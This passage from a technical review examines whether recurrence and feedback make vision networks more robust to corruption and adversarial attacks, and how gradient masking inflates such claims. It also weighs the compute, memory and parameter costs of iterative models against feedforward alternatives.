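Removing the spatial mask lowered ORA's accuracy by more than six points. Removing feature binding did not significantly change accuracy, but it made ORA need more passes to reach an answer. Reconstruction without feedback does not seem to be enough, since CapsNet, an earlier model with similar slots and a decoder, reached only 75.14 percent.

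The researchers also trained ORA on photographs from 16 broad ImageNet classes and tested it on ImageNet-C. At high severity, its accuracy was on average more than 7 points higher than a ResNet-50's, and up to 35 points higher under Gaussian noise. The ResNet-50 did as well or slightly better on some types of blur, and better on pixelation. These results are promising but preliminary, because Ahn and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per model. ORA also had 67 million parameters to the ResNet-50's 24 million, and it received extra information in training, because a segmentation model marked the outline of each object for it to reconstruct. A ResNet-50 trained with the same outlines would have been a fairer control.

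### Reaction times and errors

If people also recognize difficult digits by repeated reconstruction, they should take longer on images that ORA needs more passes to recognize. Ahn and colleagues asked more than 140 people to press a key as soon as they recognized a corrupted digit. Their average reaction time was 985 ms for images that ORA recognized in one pass, 1,170 ms for two or three passes, and 1,265 ms for four or five. Across individual images, the correlation between reaction time and number of passes was 0.33, so the number of passes accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in reaction time.

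This only weakly supports reconstruction in particular. ORA makes another pass whenever its output is too uncertain, and people are slower on ambiguous digits for many possible reasons. The uncertainty of a feedforward network's output might predict reaction times about as well.

ORA sometimes joins specks of noise into a line and reads a 4 as a 9, or treats a zigzag of noise as part of the digit and reads a 1 as a 7. The process that completes a damaged digit can evidently also add strokes that aren't there. When 184 people compared pairs of wrong answers, one from ORA and one from the feedforward network, they judged ORA's to be the more plausible human mistake for every type of corruption tested.

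### Selecting locations with sequential attention

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) uses top-down selection without reconstruction. A ResNet-152 processes the image once and produces a grid of features. A recurrent controller then sends a query to the grid, and locations that match the query get more weight. The controller receives the weighted sum of the features, updates its state and sends new queries, for up to 16 steps. The feedback affects only what the controller reads from the grid.

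All the networks in the study were adversarially trained. Under targeted PGD with 1,000 iterations and a perturbation of 16/255, the ordinary ResNet-152 was 29.5 percent accurate. The attention model reached 34.0 percent with two steps, 38.0 percent with four and 38.7 percent with sixteen, so most of the gain came within the first four steps. The gain at two steps may be partly due to the grid, which had 28 by 28 locations instead of the usual 7 by 7. With more thorough adversarial training, the 16-step model reached 46.1 percent and the ResNet-152 36.2 percent.

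SPSA was weaker than PGD against this model, as expected, leaving an accuracy of 59.6 percent. The results therefore show no sign of the anomaly found with CNN-F, though Zoran and colleagues note that PGD may not be the best attack on a sequential model. When any wrong class counted as a success for the attack, accuracy at 16/255 dropped to 9.8 percent for the attention model and 6.3 percent for the ResNet-152.

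Adversarial training seems to be essential here. *Multi-Glimpse Network* (2021) describes a model that also examines an image in several steps but was not adversarially trained. Under PGD with four rounds, its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 44.2 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for a ResNet-50. With 300 rounds, the model's accuracy fell to 10.86 percent.

### AbSViT

*Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* (Shi, Darrell and Wang, 2023) combines selection with reconstruction in a vision transformer. Such a network divides an image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly mixes information between tokens. The paper's version, AbSViT, makes one forward pass and then weights each output token by how well it matches a cue. Decoders send the weighted tokens back to every layer, where they influence a second forward pass. The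 cue can be a question about the image or the name of a class. For ordinary classification, it is a learned vector that is the same for every image and roughly picks out the foreground.

The decoders learn to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above. Shi and colleagues used the reconstruction loss to train only the decoders, because training the features to support reconstruction too made classification worse.

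The smallest version allows the contributions of feedback, selection and reconstruction to be compared. Lower corruption error is better.

| Network | Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 71.1 |
| Feedback without selection by a cue | 67.8 |
| AbSViT without the reconstruction loss | 69.0 |
| AbSViT | 66.7 |

Feedback without selection gives three-quarters of the improvement, and training the decoders to reconstruct accounts for 2.3 points. The total gain is smaller in larger networks, where the error falls from 49.3 to 48.3. AbSViT's second pass at least doubles the computation, and the study has no control that makes two passes without feedback. The paper also reports better results on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. It calls these images "adversarial", but they don't test resistance to computed perturbations.

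### When the first guess is wrong

Suppose a noisy image shows a 3. The strokes that a 3 and a 5 share add 6 to each score. The upper right stroke adds 2 to the score for a 3, but a smudge at the upper left, where a 5 would have a stroke, adds 2.5 to the score for a 5. The network guesses 5, by 8.5 to 8. If it now masks everything outside the shape of a typical 5, the upper right stroke disappears and the 5 leads by 8.5 to 6, so the network becomes more confident without gaining any evidence.

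Reconstructing both candidates would avoid the mistake. If a real 5 has a stroke of strength 4 at the upper left, the reconstructed 5 differs from the smudge by 1.5 and lacks the upper right stroke of strength 2, for a total error of 3.5. The reconstructed 3 lacks only the smudge, for an error of 2.5, so the 3 fits better even though it had the lower score.

ORA's feature binding compares all the candidates, while its mask follows only the leading one. Even when the leading candidate is wrong, the mask can help correct it. In one of the paper's examples, the mask removes noise around a 3 that ORA first classified as a 5, and the next pass gives the right answer. This can work because the decoder reconstructs the 5 from that image's features, so the reconstruction may keep much of the 3's shape. When the evidence for two digits is balanced, ORA can also alternate between them instead of settling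 on the first.

It is unclear how often ORA corrects a wrong first guess. The paper reports that masking corrected over 90 percent of wrong first guesses, but later gives the figure as about 6 percent. Neither figure fits the accuracy results. Accuracy without masking was about 85 percent, so about 15 percent of first guesses were probably wrong. Correcting 90 percent of these would have raised accuracy to over 98 percent, and correcting 6 percent would have raised it by less than one percentage point, but masking raised it by a little over six points. The second figure may therefore mean 6 percent of all images, in which case masking corrected somewhat less than half of the wrong guesses.

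CNN-F is partly protected against confirming a mistake because it generates features from the scores for all classes and moves toward them in small steps. However, it uses the original image features only as a starting point, whereas Predify feeds the image in again at every time step. If the generated features stayed the same, only 35 percent of the original value would remain after ten iterations with $\eta=0.1$. Running CNN-F for longer could therefore strengthen a wrong guess as well as a right one.

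Feedback can also amplify noise without any explicit guess about the object. *Feedback-Gated Rectified Linear Units* (2023) added feedback to autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. The feedback made them more robust to noise on handwritten digits but much more sensitive to it on CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper suggests that the feedback had learned something different on the photographs and compounded the noise instead of correcting it.

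Besides altering an object's features, an attacker can exploit top-down selection to change where the network looks. When Shi and colleagues showed AbSViT two photographs side by side, its answer shifted toward whichever class they cued. In the model of Zoran and colleagues, the cue comes from a controller whose state depends on the image. In one of their examples, the attack made some branches in the background look slightly like a bloodhound. Part of the model's attention moved from the main object to the branches, and the model gave the wrong label.

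## Testing iterative models against adversarial attacks

PGD did less damage to CNN-F when it targeted the full loop than when it targeted only the first pass, which suggests that the loop masked useful gradients. This can happen in any iterative model, which repeatedly updates its activity or the image itself before producing an output. Iterative models include recurrent networks and defenses that add a repeated correction to an ordinary classifier.

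### How a loop can hide its gradient

To attack the last time step, PGD needs to know how the image affects the final output. Backpropagation calculates this by multiplying the effects of all the steps in between, so a long loop produces a long product. Suppose an image sets a unit to some value $h$ between 0 and 1, and the loop then repeats the update

$$h\leftarrow 3h^2-2h^3$$

This pushes values above 0.5 toward 1 and values below 0.5 toward 0. The network outputs "shirt" if the unit's final value is above 0.5 and "coat" if it is below.

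The unit starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.803 after three steps and almost exactly 1 after eight. The gradient of the result with respect to the starting value is about 2.4 after three steps but 0.0000003 after eight. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient could guide it, but after a few more steps a computer will typically round the gradient to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Yet lowering the starting value from 0.6 to 0.4 still changes the answer to "coat", so the loop has masked the gradient.

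Gradients vanish most easily when the image affects only the start of the loop. Predify is less prone to this because it feeds the image in at every time step, so the image affects the last step directly as well as through the earlier ones.

Gradients can also explode. The update above multiplies small differences near 0.5 by 1.5 at each step, which compounds to a factor of about 438 over 15 steps. In a network with many units, a gradient this steep may describe the loss only very near the current image, so a normal attack step can overshoot.

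Some updates, such as rounding a value or stopping the loop once the network is confident enough, have no useful gradient. An attacker can get around this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It uses the real update in the forward pass but calculates the gradient as if the update were a similar, smooth function, often one that returns its input unchanged. Croce and colleagues point out that this substitution can work less well when a procedure has many iterations.

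An attack may also target the wrong time step. A perturbation computed for the first pass may not work on the last, or vice versa, so a model can look robust simply because its output is taken from a step that the attacker did not target.

### What an adequate test includes

Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks, which use knowledge of how the defense works, the most important part of any test. For an iterative model, this means computing gradients through the whole unrolled computation. If those gradients are poor, the attacker can target an intermediate step, or average the gradients from several steps to find a perturbation that works on all of them. In the shirt example, an attack on the third step can follow a gradient of 2.4, and the perturbation it finds also changes the final answer.

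The test should also include gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs, and transfer attacks from a substitute as similar to the model as possible. For a recurrent network, the obvious substitute is the same network without its loop or with fewer time steps. If either kind of attack is more effective than the white-box attacks, gradient masking is the likely cause.

The researchers should then make the attack stronger until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of rounds and checking whether the attack fools more images. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 rounds, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing as the limit rises. If each pixel can change by half the brightness range, an attacker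 can turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Models with random behavior need extra care, because a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. The attacker should average the gradient over many runs, or fix the random values to check that the attack works without randomness. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could still pass every item on their checklist, so a good test can make robustness more plausible but can't prove it.

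### Nine defenses that iterate at test time

Croce and colleagues ran tests like these on nine published defenses. Seven repeatedly alter the image before it reaches the classifier, and two alter or extend the computation inside the classifier. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a maximum perturbation of 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control). The last column shows the same classifier's accuracy without the defense.

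| What the defense does before answering | Claimed | Retested | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the activity through a neural-ODE layer | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Corrects the activity in each layer (closed-loop control) | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the first answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
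| Alters the image so that two transformed copies get similar outputs | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Alters the image so that a trained discriminator judges it clean | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Does the same with another discriminator | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Alters the image to restore structure found in natural images | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

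Five of the classifiers were already robust, and none became more robust with the defense. The other four had almost no robustness. Adding noise and removing it helped one of them, raising its accuracy from zero to 33.7 percent. Repeated correction can therefore protect an otherwise defenseless classifier to some extent, but several classifiers in the table are more robust without any loop.

A defense that only raises a classifier's confidence in its first answer can't make it more robust because, apart from small numerical errors, it never changes the answer. But it flattens the loss around the image, which gives gradient-based attacks little gradient to follow. When Croce and colleagues tested it with an attack that uses only the predicted label, accuracy was 66.6 percent with or without the defense. Feedback that only strengthens a network's first guess could produce the same false gain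 in measured robustness.

In the original evaluation of the defense that compares two transformed copies, the single-step FGSM often did more damage than PGD, which was a warning sign. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from the intermediate images that the defense produces and ran their attack for 1,000 rounds, reducing accuracy to 3.7 percent. The original 51.02 percent came from FGSM perturbations computed on the classifier alone, so targeting the intermediate images was only one of several changes that strengthened the attack and contributed to the drop.

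### Closed-loop control

Closed-loop control, which Chen, Li and Zhang proposed in 2021, is the most similar of the nine to Predify. Both adjust activity inside the network to reduce a reconstruction error, and both learn from ordinary images what the activity should look like. Closed-loop control compares each layer's activity with a compressed version of itself, while Predify predicts one block from another.

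The idea behind it is that an adversarial perturbation pushes activity further from normal patterns with every layer. For each layer $l$, the method learns a projection $P^l$ that keeps only the main patterns in its activity. During recognition, it adds a correction $u^l$ to the activity $h^l$ and adjusts all the corrections together by gradient descent. In simplified form, it looks for

$$\min_{u}\sum_l\big\|(h^l+u^l)-P^l(h^l+u^l)\big\|^2$$

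Suppose two units always have equal activity for clean images. If a perturbation changes their activity from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.8), the method restores it to (1, 1), the nearest normal pattern. But if the perturbation changes the activity to (1.2, 1.2), the reconstruction error is zero and the method corrects nothing. An attacker who knows this can look for perturbations that keep the activity within normal patterns. Predify's error correction could have the same weakness.

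Chen, Li and Zhang reported 50 percent robust accuracy at 2/255, but they had computed the perturbations on the classifier without its corrections. They argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because it would have to drive the corrections to zero and because the gradients of the correction process were too hard to calculate. Croce and colleagues reject both arguments, since the defense can fail with nonzero corrections and an attacker can approximate the gradients.

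No trained model was available, so the replication used a new version built from a small ResNet. It classified 89.1 percent of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 34.5 percent under the original type of attack, PGD with 20 rounds on the uncorrected classifier, which reproduced much of the reported gain.

For their own attack, they let the defense finish its corrections and then treated those corrections as constants. This leaves a single ordinary forward pass with a usable gradient, although it ignores how the corrections depend on the image. With this gradient, the same 20 rounds of PGD reduced accuracy from 34.5 to 9.5 percent. AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, reduced it to 5.6 percent over 100 rounds.

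The classifier alone scored zero, so closed-loop control may offer a little real protection. But the attack still used an approximate gradient, and a better one might remove that protection too. The drop from 34.5 to 9.5 percent is especially convincing because only the gradient changed, while the model, perturbation limit and number of rounds stayed the same.

### The neural-ODE defense

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) describes how a quantity changes continuously over time. A neural-ODE layer learns such an equation for its activity and solves it numerically in many small steps, so it behaves much like a recurrent layer with very short time steps. The defense trains the layer so that its activity settles at stable points. If two slightly different inputs lead to the same stable point, the layer's activity ends up the same for both.

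The layer's designers reported that adding it to an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy from 53.69 to 57.76 percent. They ran AutoAttack on the full model and also tested the model on perturbations that AutoAttack had generated against the original classifier. The second test was flawed because AutoAttack by default returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. The original classifier resisted most of the attacks, so most of the transferred images contained no perturbation.

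Croce and colleagues transferred perturbed versions of all the images to the model with the ODE layer, including those that had raised the loss without fooling the original classifier. On 1,000 test images, the model kept 52.2 percent accuracy, compared with 53.9 percent for the original classifier. It had appeared to reach 60.9 percent with AutoAttack's default output. For a larger classifier, the layer had reportedly raised accuracy from 66.56 to 71.28 percent, but it was 64.20 percent when retested.

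A gap of 1.7 points is 17 images, too few to show that the layer does harm. But there is no sign of the benefit expected from stable activity. Stability helps only if the perturbed activity stays in the region from which it settles at the correct point, and an attacker looks for perturbations that push it out.

### A later defense with two passes

Not every defense since then has failed an adaptive test. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) uses the answer from one pass to guide a second. The method ranks the units in a late layer by their importance to each class. The first pass gives a provisional answer, and the second keeps mainly the units important to that answer and silences the rest.

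Kulkarni and Weng followed the recommendations of Croce and colleagues and designed several attacks specifically for their method. The average gain was 1.5 percent under these adaptive attacks, compared with 2.6 percent for CIFAR-10 on a standard benchmark. They acknowledge that silencing units can't help if the first pass gives the wrong answer, and that an attacker could exploit this. To make the first answer harder to change, they average the outputs for several copies of the image with random noise added. Part of the small gain may therefore come from this averaging rather than from the first pass's guidance.

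### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) takes recurrence to its limit. It has a layer $f$ that receives the image $x$ and its own activity $z$, and its answer comes from the activity $z^*$ that the layer no longer changes:

$$z^*=f(z^*;x)$$

Once a numerical solver reaches this equilibrium, the model's gradient depends only on the equilibrium, not on the solver's steps. For example, the rule $z\leftarrow 0.5z+x$ settles at $2x$, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is 2. If the solver starts at zero and stops after two steps, the activity is $1.5x$ and the true gradient is 1.5, but the equilibrium formula still gives 2. In a network with many units, this kind of error can change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

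In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) adversarially trained a deep equilibrium model on CIFAR-10 with only eight solver steps, too few to reach equilibrium. PGD raised its accuracy from 78.24 percent on clean images to 79.97 percent. When the gradient was instead computed by unrolling a few steps, PGD reduced accuracy to 37.07 percent. Square, a gradient-free attack, reduced it to 5.95 percent.

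Running PGD for 1,000 iterations instead of 10 hardly changed either PGD result. Accuracy had stopped falling only because the gradients were wrong, so adding iterations does not replace testing with a gradient-free attack.

DEQs that did reach equilibrium had a subtler problem. When Yang and colleagues took predictions from intermediate solver steps, these looked more robust under standard PGD than the final prediction. In a model with 50 solver steps, the best intermediate prediction was 75.25 percent accurate under attack, compared with 37.77 percent for the final one.

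To attack the early answers directly, the researchers estimated gradients in two ways. The first method updates a gradient estimate alongside the solver, so each step has its own estimate. The second starts from an intermediate state, runs a few ordinary updates and backpropagates through them. The first method reduced the early answer's accuracy from 75.25 to 12.44 percent. The early answer had looked robust only because the standard attack targeted a different step.

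Averaging activity over all solver steps gave a more reliable answer than using any single step. The table compares adversarially trained DEQs that use this average with ordinary networks of similar size. For the DEQs, each robust accuracy is the lowest across the different ways of computing the gradient.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 10 rounds | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
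| Smaller DEQ | 10 million | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| Larger DEQ | 48 million | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that DEQs are competitive with ordinary networks or even slightly more robust. "Competitive" seems fair, but the case for "more robust" depends on the larger DEQ's 54.09 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Ten rounds of PGD, normally a weaker attack, reduced the same model to 51.70 percent. If we compare each model's lowest accuracy, the two DEQs trail the ordinary networks by 1.4 and 0.5 points.

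The researchers suggest that AutoAttack is weaker here because it adapts too closely to the approximate gradients it receives. If so, better gradients might lower the DEQs' accuracy further. A DEQ without adversarial training scored zero at its final state under standard PGD, so running a loop to equilibrium gave no protection by itself.

### Current levels on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust models. A 2024 copy of its CIFAR-10 table, included in *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website, lists a best robust accuracy of 71.07 percent under AutoAttack. The top network, a wide ResNet trained with an additional 50 million synthetic images, classified 93.27 percent of clean images correctly. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* was second, with a robust accuracy of 70.69 percent.

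*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a larger network, WideResNet-94-16, first and the former runner-up fifth, but does not give the leader's exact score. The new record is therefore above 71 percent, about 20 points higher than the larger DEQ. That gap does not measure the effect of recurrence, because the leading networks are larger and the 2024 leaders had far more training images.

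RobustBench does not accept models with an optimization loop because such defenses often only make gradient-based attacks harder, according to its instructions as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. The rule might exclude a network like Predify, which follows a gradient of its prediction error at each time step. Researchers therefore can't always use the leaderboard to check a claim about an iterative model, and have to design suitable attacks themselves.

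### Refinement steps in a motion model

Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* that recurrence helps under white-box attack. They mainly study FlyNet, a recurrent network based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, and compare it with several artificial networks, including RAFT. RAFT estimates how each part of an image moves between two video frames, then repeatedly refines that estimate using the same frames. The researchers ran it with 1, 6 and 12 refinement steps, which changes the amount of recurrence but not the number of parameters.

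The task was to decide whether an approaching object would hit the observer. A small decoder, trained separately for each version, made this decision from the network's activity. The attacker could change only the object's surface texture, which moved with the object through the rendered scene. Robustness was the average accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, with 1 as the maximum.

Under white-box PGD with a limit on the change to each texture value, RAFT's robustness was 0.674 when the model ran for one step, 0.703 for six and 0.793 for twelve. When the limit applied to the total size of the change, robustness rose from 0.625 to 0.657 and 0.766. But running the model for more steps made no clear difference under transfer attacks or NES, a gradient-free attack. The 12-step version was the most vulnerable of the three to fog and to random shifts of the whole image, although the loss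 under fog was small.

Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that extra refinement steps weakened white-box attacks but left black-box attacks as effective as before. They describe repeated refinement as a candidate for improving robustness to white-box attacks, but gradient masking explains the results at least as well. The extra steps may have made the gradients less informative without removing the damaging textures, which would weaken only the white-box attacks.

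The relative strength of the attacks also suggests masking. With six steps, white-box PGD did more damage than the transferred textures, as expected (0.703 against 0.744), but with twelve steps the transferred textures did more (0.741 against 0.793). The network's apparent improvement under white-box attack coincides with this reversal, which Carlini and colleagues treat as a sign of masking. Garcia-Duran and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

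NES was probably too weak to help settle the matter, because it estimated each gradient from 15 samples, while a texture has 16,384 values (128 by 128). The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on perturbation size, never made the 12-step version misclassify 80 percent of the frames. When an attack without such a limit fails, there is usually a problem with the attack, though this is less certain when the attacker controls only part of the scene.

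Some of the evidence does suggest a real benefit. The 12-step version was also the most robust of the three to flicker and two kinds of random noise, none of which depends on gradients. In a version of RAFT retrained on the coarse images that FlyNet receives, more steps had little or no consistent effect under PGD (0.631, 0.651 and 0.632), so extra steps do not always make a network look more robust to this attack. However, the study trained only one copy of each network, so differences between training runs could also explain part of the pattern.

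A better test would compute textures on the 1-step and 6-step versions, apply them to the 12-step version, and count a trial as a failure if any texture fools it. The versions share their weights, so they should be very good substitutes for each other.

The researchers fooled FlyNet with optimized textures, without using its gradients or outputs. They chose textures to reverse the correlation between neighboring points in the image over time, a simple motion signal that can be calculated from the video alone. The network's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. The same signal reverses in an illusion that makes flies and people see motion in the wrong direction. An attacker who understands what a model computes may therefore succeed even when the model's gradients are masked.

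### The attacks behind the main claims

Among the image classifiers with loops or feedback, the sequential attention model of Zoran and colleagues and the DEQs faced some of the strongest attacks, and both depended on adversarial training for their robustness. The evidence that the other models are robust is weaker.

| Model | Attacks behind the claim | Not tested in the original study |
|---|---|---|
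| Predify | Targeted iterative attacks, plus a black-box attack on 100 images | Untargeted attacks, and images that the network misclassifies at some time steps |
| CNN-F | PGD and SPSA on the first pass and the full loop | The worst result for each image across all attacks |
| Feedback networks of Greco and colleagues | FGSM perturbations from a separate feedforward network | White-box or iterative attacks |
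| Sequential attention | PGD with up to 1,000 rounds, and SPSA | Attacks designed for a sequential model |
| Closed-loop control | PGD on the classifier without corrections | Attacks that take the corrections into account, which Croce and colleagues later ran |
| Neural-ODE defense | AutoAttack, both direct and transferred | Transfer of perturbations that had failed on the original classifier, which Croce and colleagues later ran |
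| DEQs | PGD with 10 rounds and AutoAttack, using gradients from final and intermediate states | The worst result for each image across all attacks |
| RAFT with 12 steps | PGD with 100 rounds, Carlini–Wagner, NES and transfer | Gradients from intermediate refinement steps, and more than one trained copy |

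## What the extra processing costs and what else the same effort buys

Even where recurrence makes a network more robust, using the same resources for a feedforward network might improve robustness more. Four resources matter here. Parameters take up storage and require training data. Operations per image, often counted in multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition), largely determine energy use. Delay is the time until the network produces its output, and it depends on how many operations have to wait for earlier ones. Training memory is the memory needed to calculate how to adjust the weights. Recurrence can reduce the number of parameters, but running a network for more steps increases the other three.

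### One layer run for eight steps

Suppose a layer has 128 input maps, 128 output maps and 3×3 kernels. Ignoring the constants, it has

$$3\times3\times128\times128=147{,}456$$

weights. On maps of 28 by 28 positions, it uses every weight once per position, which takes about 116 million multiply-adds.

Adding a lateral connection of the same size doubles the number of weights to 294,912. Over eight steps, the bottom-up convolution runs eight times and the lateral one seven times, because there is no earlier activity at the first step. These fifteen convolutions take about 1.73 billion multiply-adds.

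If the input from below stays the same, the network can compute the bottom-up part once and reuse it. That leaves eight convolutions, or 0.92 billion multiply-adds. This works for a first layer that receives a still image. Higher layers usually have to recompute the bottom-up part, because the layers below them change at every step.

A chain of fifteen separate feedforward layers would match the 1.73 billion operations, but with 2.2 million weights.

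| Design | Weights | Multiply-adds | Convolutions in a row | Activity values stored in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feedforward layer | 147,456 | 0.12 billion | 1 | 0.10 million |
| Recurrent layer, eight steps | 294,912 | 1.73 billion | 8 | 0.80 million |
| The same, bottom-up part computed once | 294,912 | 0.92 billion | 8 | 0.80 million |
| Fifteen separate layers | 2,211,840 | 1.73 billion | 15 | 1.51 million |

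The recurrent layer needs only eight convolutions in a row because the bottom-up and lateral convolutions in each step can run in parallel. But the steps have to run in order. A single, much wider feedforward layer could use the same number of operations with less delay because it could do most of them at once.

### Stopping once the network is confident

A recurrent network does not have to run for the same number of steps on every image. It can stop as soon as the entropy of its output falls below a threshold, as the networks of Greco and colleagues did. If the network gives class $i$ a probability $p_i$, the entropy is

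$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability. For three classes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.90. If another step changes them to 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, it drops to 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would stop there.

If 60 percent of images stop after one step and the rest need all eight, the recurrent layer in the example uses 0.76 billion multiply-adds on average, less than half of the full 1.73 billion.

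Spoerer and colleagues tested early stopping on BL, their ImageNet network with lateral connections. They averaged its outputs over all the steps so far, which was more accurate than using only the latest output, and stopped when the entropy of the average fell below a threshold. Lowering the threshold made the network slower and more accurate, until accuracy leveled off. At one setting, the network classified about half of the images quickly and with high accuracy.

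The number of steps a network takes is also related to how quickly people categorize pictures. Twenty people sorted 96 pictures into animate and inanimate objects as fast as they could. Their reaction times correlated better with the stopping times of a BL network trained on ecoset than with those of any feedforward network in the comparison, including B-U, the version of BL with separate weights for every step.

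Early stopping has limits as a way to save computation. The savings in this study are calculated from the number of steps, not measured as running time. Hardware that processes images in batches may have to wait for the slowest image in each batch. Early stopping also doesn't shorten the longest delay, which matters if an application has a fixed deadline.

Noisy images would probably reduce the savings further, because noise tends to make a classifier less certain and more images would run for the full eight steps. An adversarial perturbation can have the opposite effect, since a network that is confidently wrong at the first step stops before later steps can correct it. Spoerer and colleagues used only clean images, so their results do not show how large either effect is.

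### How the choice of control changes the verdict

In the example, a feedforward network with the same number of weights as the recurrent layer would have two layers and need 0.23 billion multiply-adds. The recurrent layer uses 7.5 times as many. A feedforward network that matched the recurrent layer's multiply-adds instead would have 7.5 times as many weights. Both comparisons are valid, but the first measures whether recurrence helps for a given number of weights, and the second measures whether it helps for a given amount of computation.

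The ImageNet results of Spoerer and colleagues show how much this matters. The same recurrent network wins, ties or loses depending on the control:

| What the comparison holds equal | Result for the recurrent network |
|---|---|
| Parameters (deeper feedforward control) | 1.7 points more accurate |
| Average operations, with early stopping | About as accurate |
| Operations, with a fixed number of steps | Slightly less accurate |
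| The whole sequence of operations, with separate weights in the control | Less accurate |

With early stopping, the two networks differed significantly only on the first pass, where the feedforward network reached 58.42 percent and the recurrent one 57.71 percent. Training the weights to support later steps apparently made the recurrent network's first answer slightly worse.

The tie in average operations is partly due to early stopping rather than recurrence. The recurrent network could use less computation on easy images and more on hard ones, while each feedforward network used the same amount on every image. Feedforward networks can stop early too, if they have readouts at intermediate layers. B-U had such readouts, but the researchers used them to predict reaction times and left B-U out of the comparison at equal average operations.

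BL's lead at equal parameters seems more secure. The lead was even larger when Spoerer and colleagues trained both networks without batch normalization (58.6 percent against 52.5 percent), which suggests that it doesn't depend on BL normalizing each time step separately.

### Recurrence as a way to keep a network small

In *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream* (2021), Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues argue that the visual cortex uses recurrence to recognize objects well with a limited number of neurons. The journal version appeared in 2022 as *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*.

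Adding standard recurrent units to a six-layer convolutional network similar to AlexNet improved its ImageNet accuracy a little. A control with the same parameters, run only long enough for every recurrent connection to act at least once, did nearly as well, so the improvement came mostly from the extra parameters, not from longer processing. Making the feedforward network wider or deeper improved accuracy more, with fewer parameters.

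The researchers then designed units with two further properties. Gating lets a unit's stored activity control how much new input gets through. Bypassing lets the first input pass to the next layer unchanged, much like a skip connection in a ResNet. They used an automated search to choose the recurrent connections and training settings, and fully trained the model that ranked in the middle after 7,000 samples. It nearly matched ResNet-34's accuracy with about 75 percent of the parameters and little more than half the layers.

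This is a good result for a small network, but the comparison covers only parameters and layers, not operations or the computation needed for the search. Not every set of loops helped. A model from the early, random phase of the search, run for all its steps, was hardly better than the six-layer network and worse than its own control, which ran only briefly.

Spoerer and colleagues got a clear gain from plain lateral connections, without gating. They suggest that earlier work found gating necessary because its plain recurrent networks had only 39 to 45 percent as many parameters as the feedforward controls, compared with 72 to 100 percent in their own study.

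Nayebi and colleagues found that, across models, accuracy was more closely related to the number of units than to the number of parameters. In the worked example, the recurrent layer has about 100,000 units, while the fifteen separate layers together have 1.5 million. Using fewer units matters for a brain, which has to grow and feed every neuron. It matters less for a computer running a trained feedforward network, because the computer can usually discard a layer's activity once the next layer has used it.

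CORnet-S beat feedforward networks on timing, but those networks scored zero by definition, so its advantage may have come only from the scoring rule. Nayebi and colleagues instead treated the successive layers of feedforward networks as successive moments. The better recurrent models still matched the times at which objects became decodable from monkey IT more closely than even ResNet-152 did. However, some shallow feedforward networks matched the times about equally well after the researchers fitted a linear mapping from the networks' activity to the IT responses.

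### Why training needs so much memory

To train a recurrent network, software usually unrolls it and applies backpropagation to all the time steps, a method known as backpropagation through time. For one unit with a recurrent weight $w$ and the update $h_t=wh_{t-1}+x$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=\sum_t \delta_t\,h_{t-1}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the effect of the activity at step $t$ on the loss. Backpropagation finds $\delta_t$ by working backward from the last step, so it needs the activity from every earlier step. The hardware therefore has to store all of it, and the memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Once the network is trained, it needs only the latest activity.

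In the example layer, one step produces 100,352 values, or about 0.4 megabytes at the usual four bytes per value. Eight steps for a batch of 100 images take about 320 megabytes, while the weights take just over one megabyte. A deep network has many such layers. Storing the activity of only some steps and recomputing the rest during the backward pass saves memory but adds computation.

Recurrent backpropagation avoids storing the steps by assuming that the network settles. Suppose $w=0.5$ and $x=1$, so the unit settles at $h^*=2$, and let the loss simply equal $h^*$. The method finds the gradient with a second loop,

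$$u\leftarrow 0.5u+1$$

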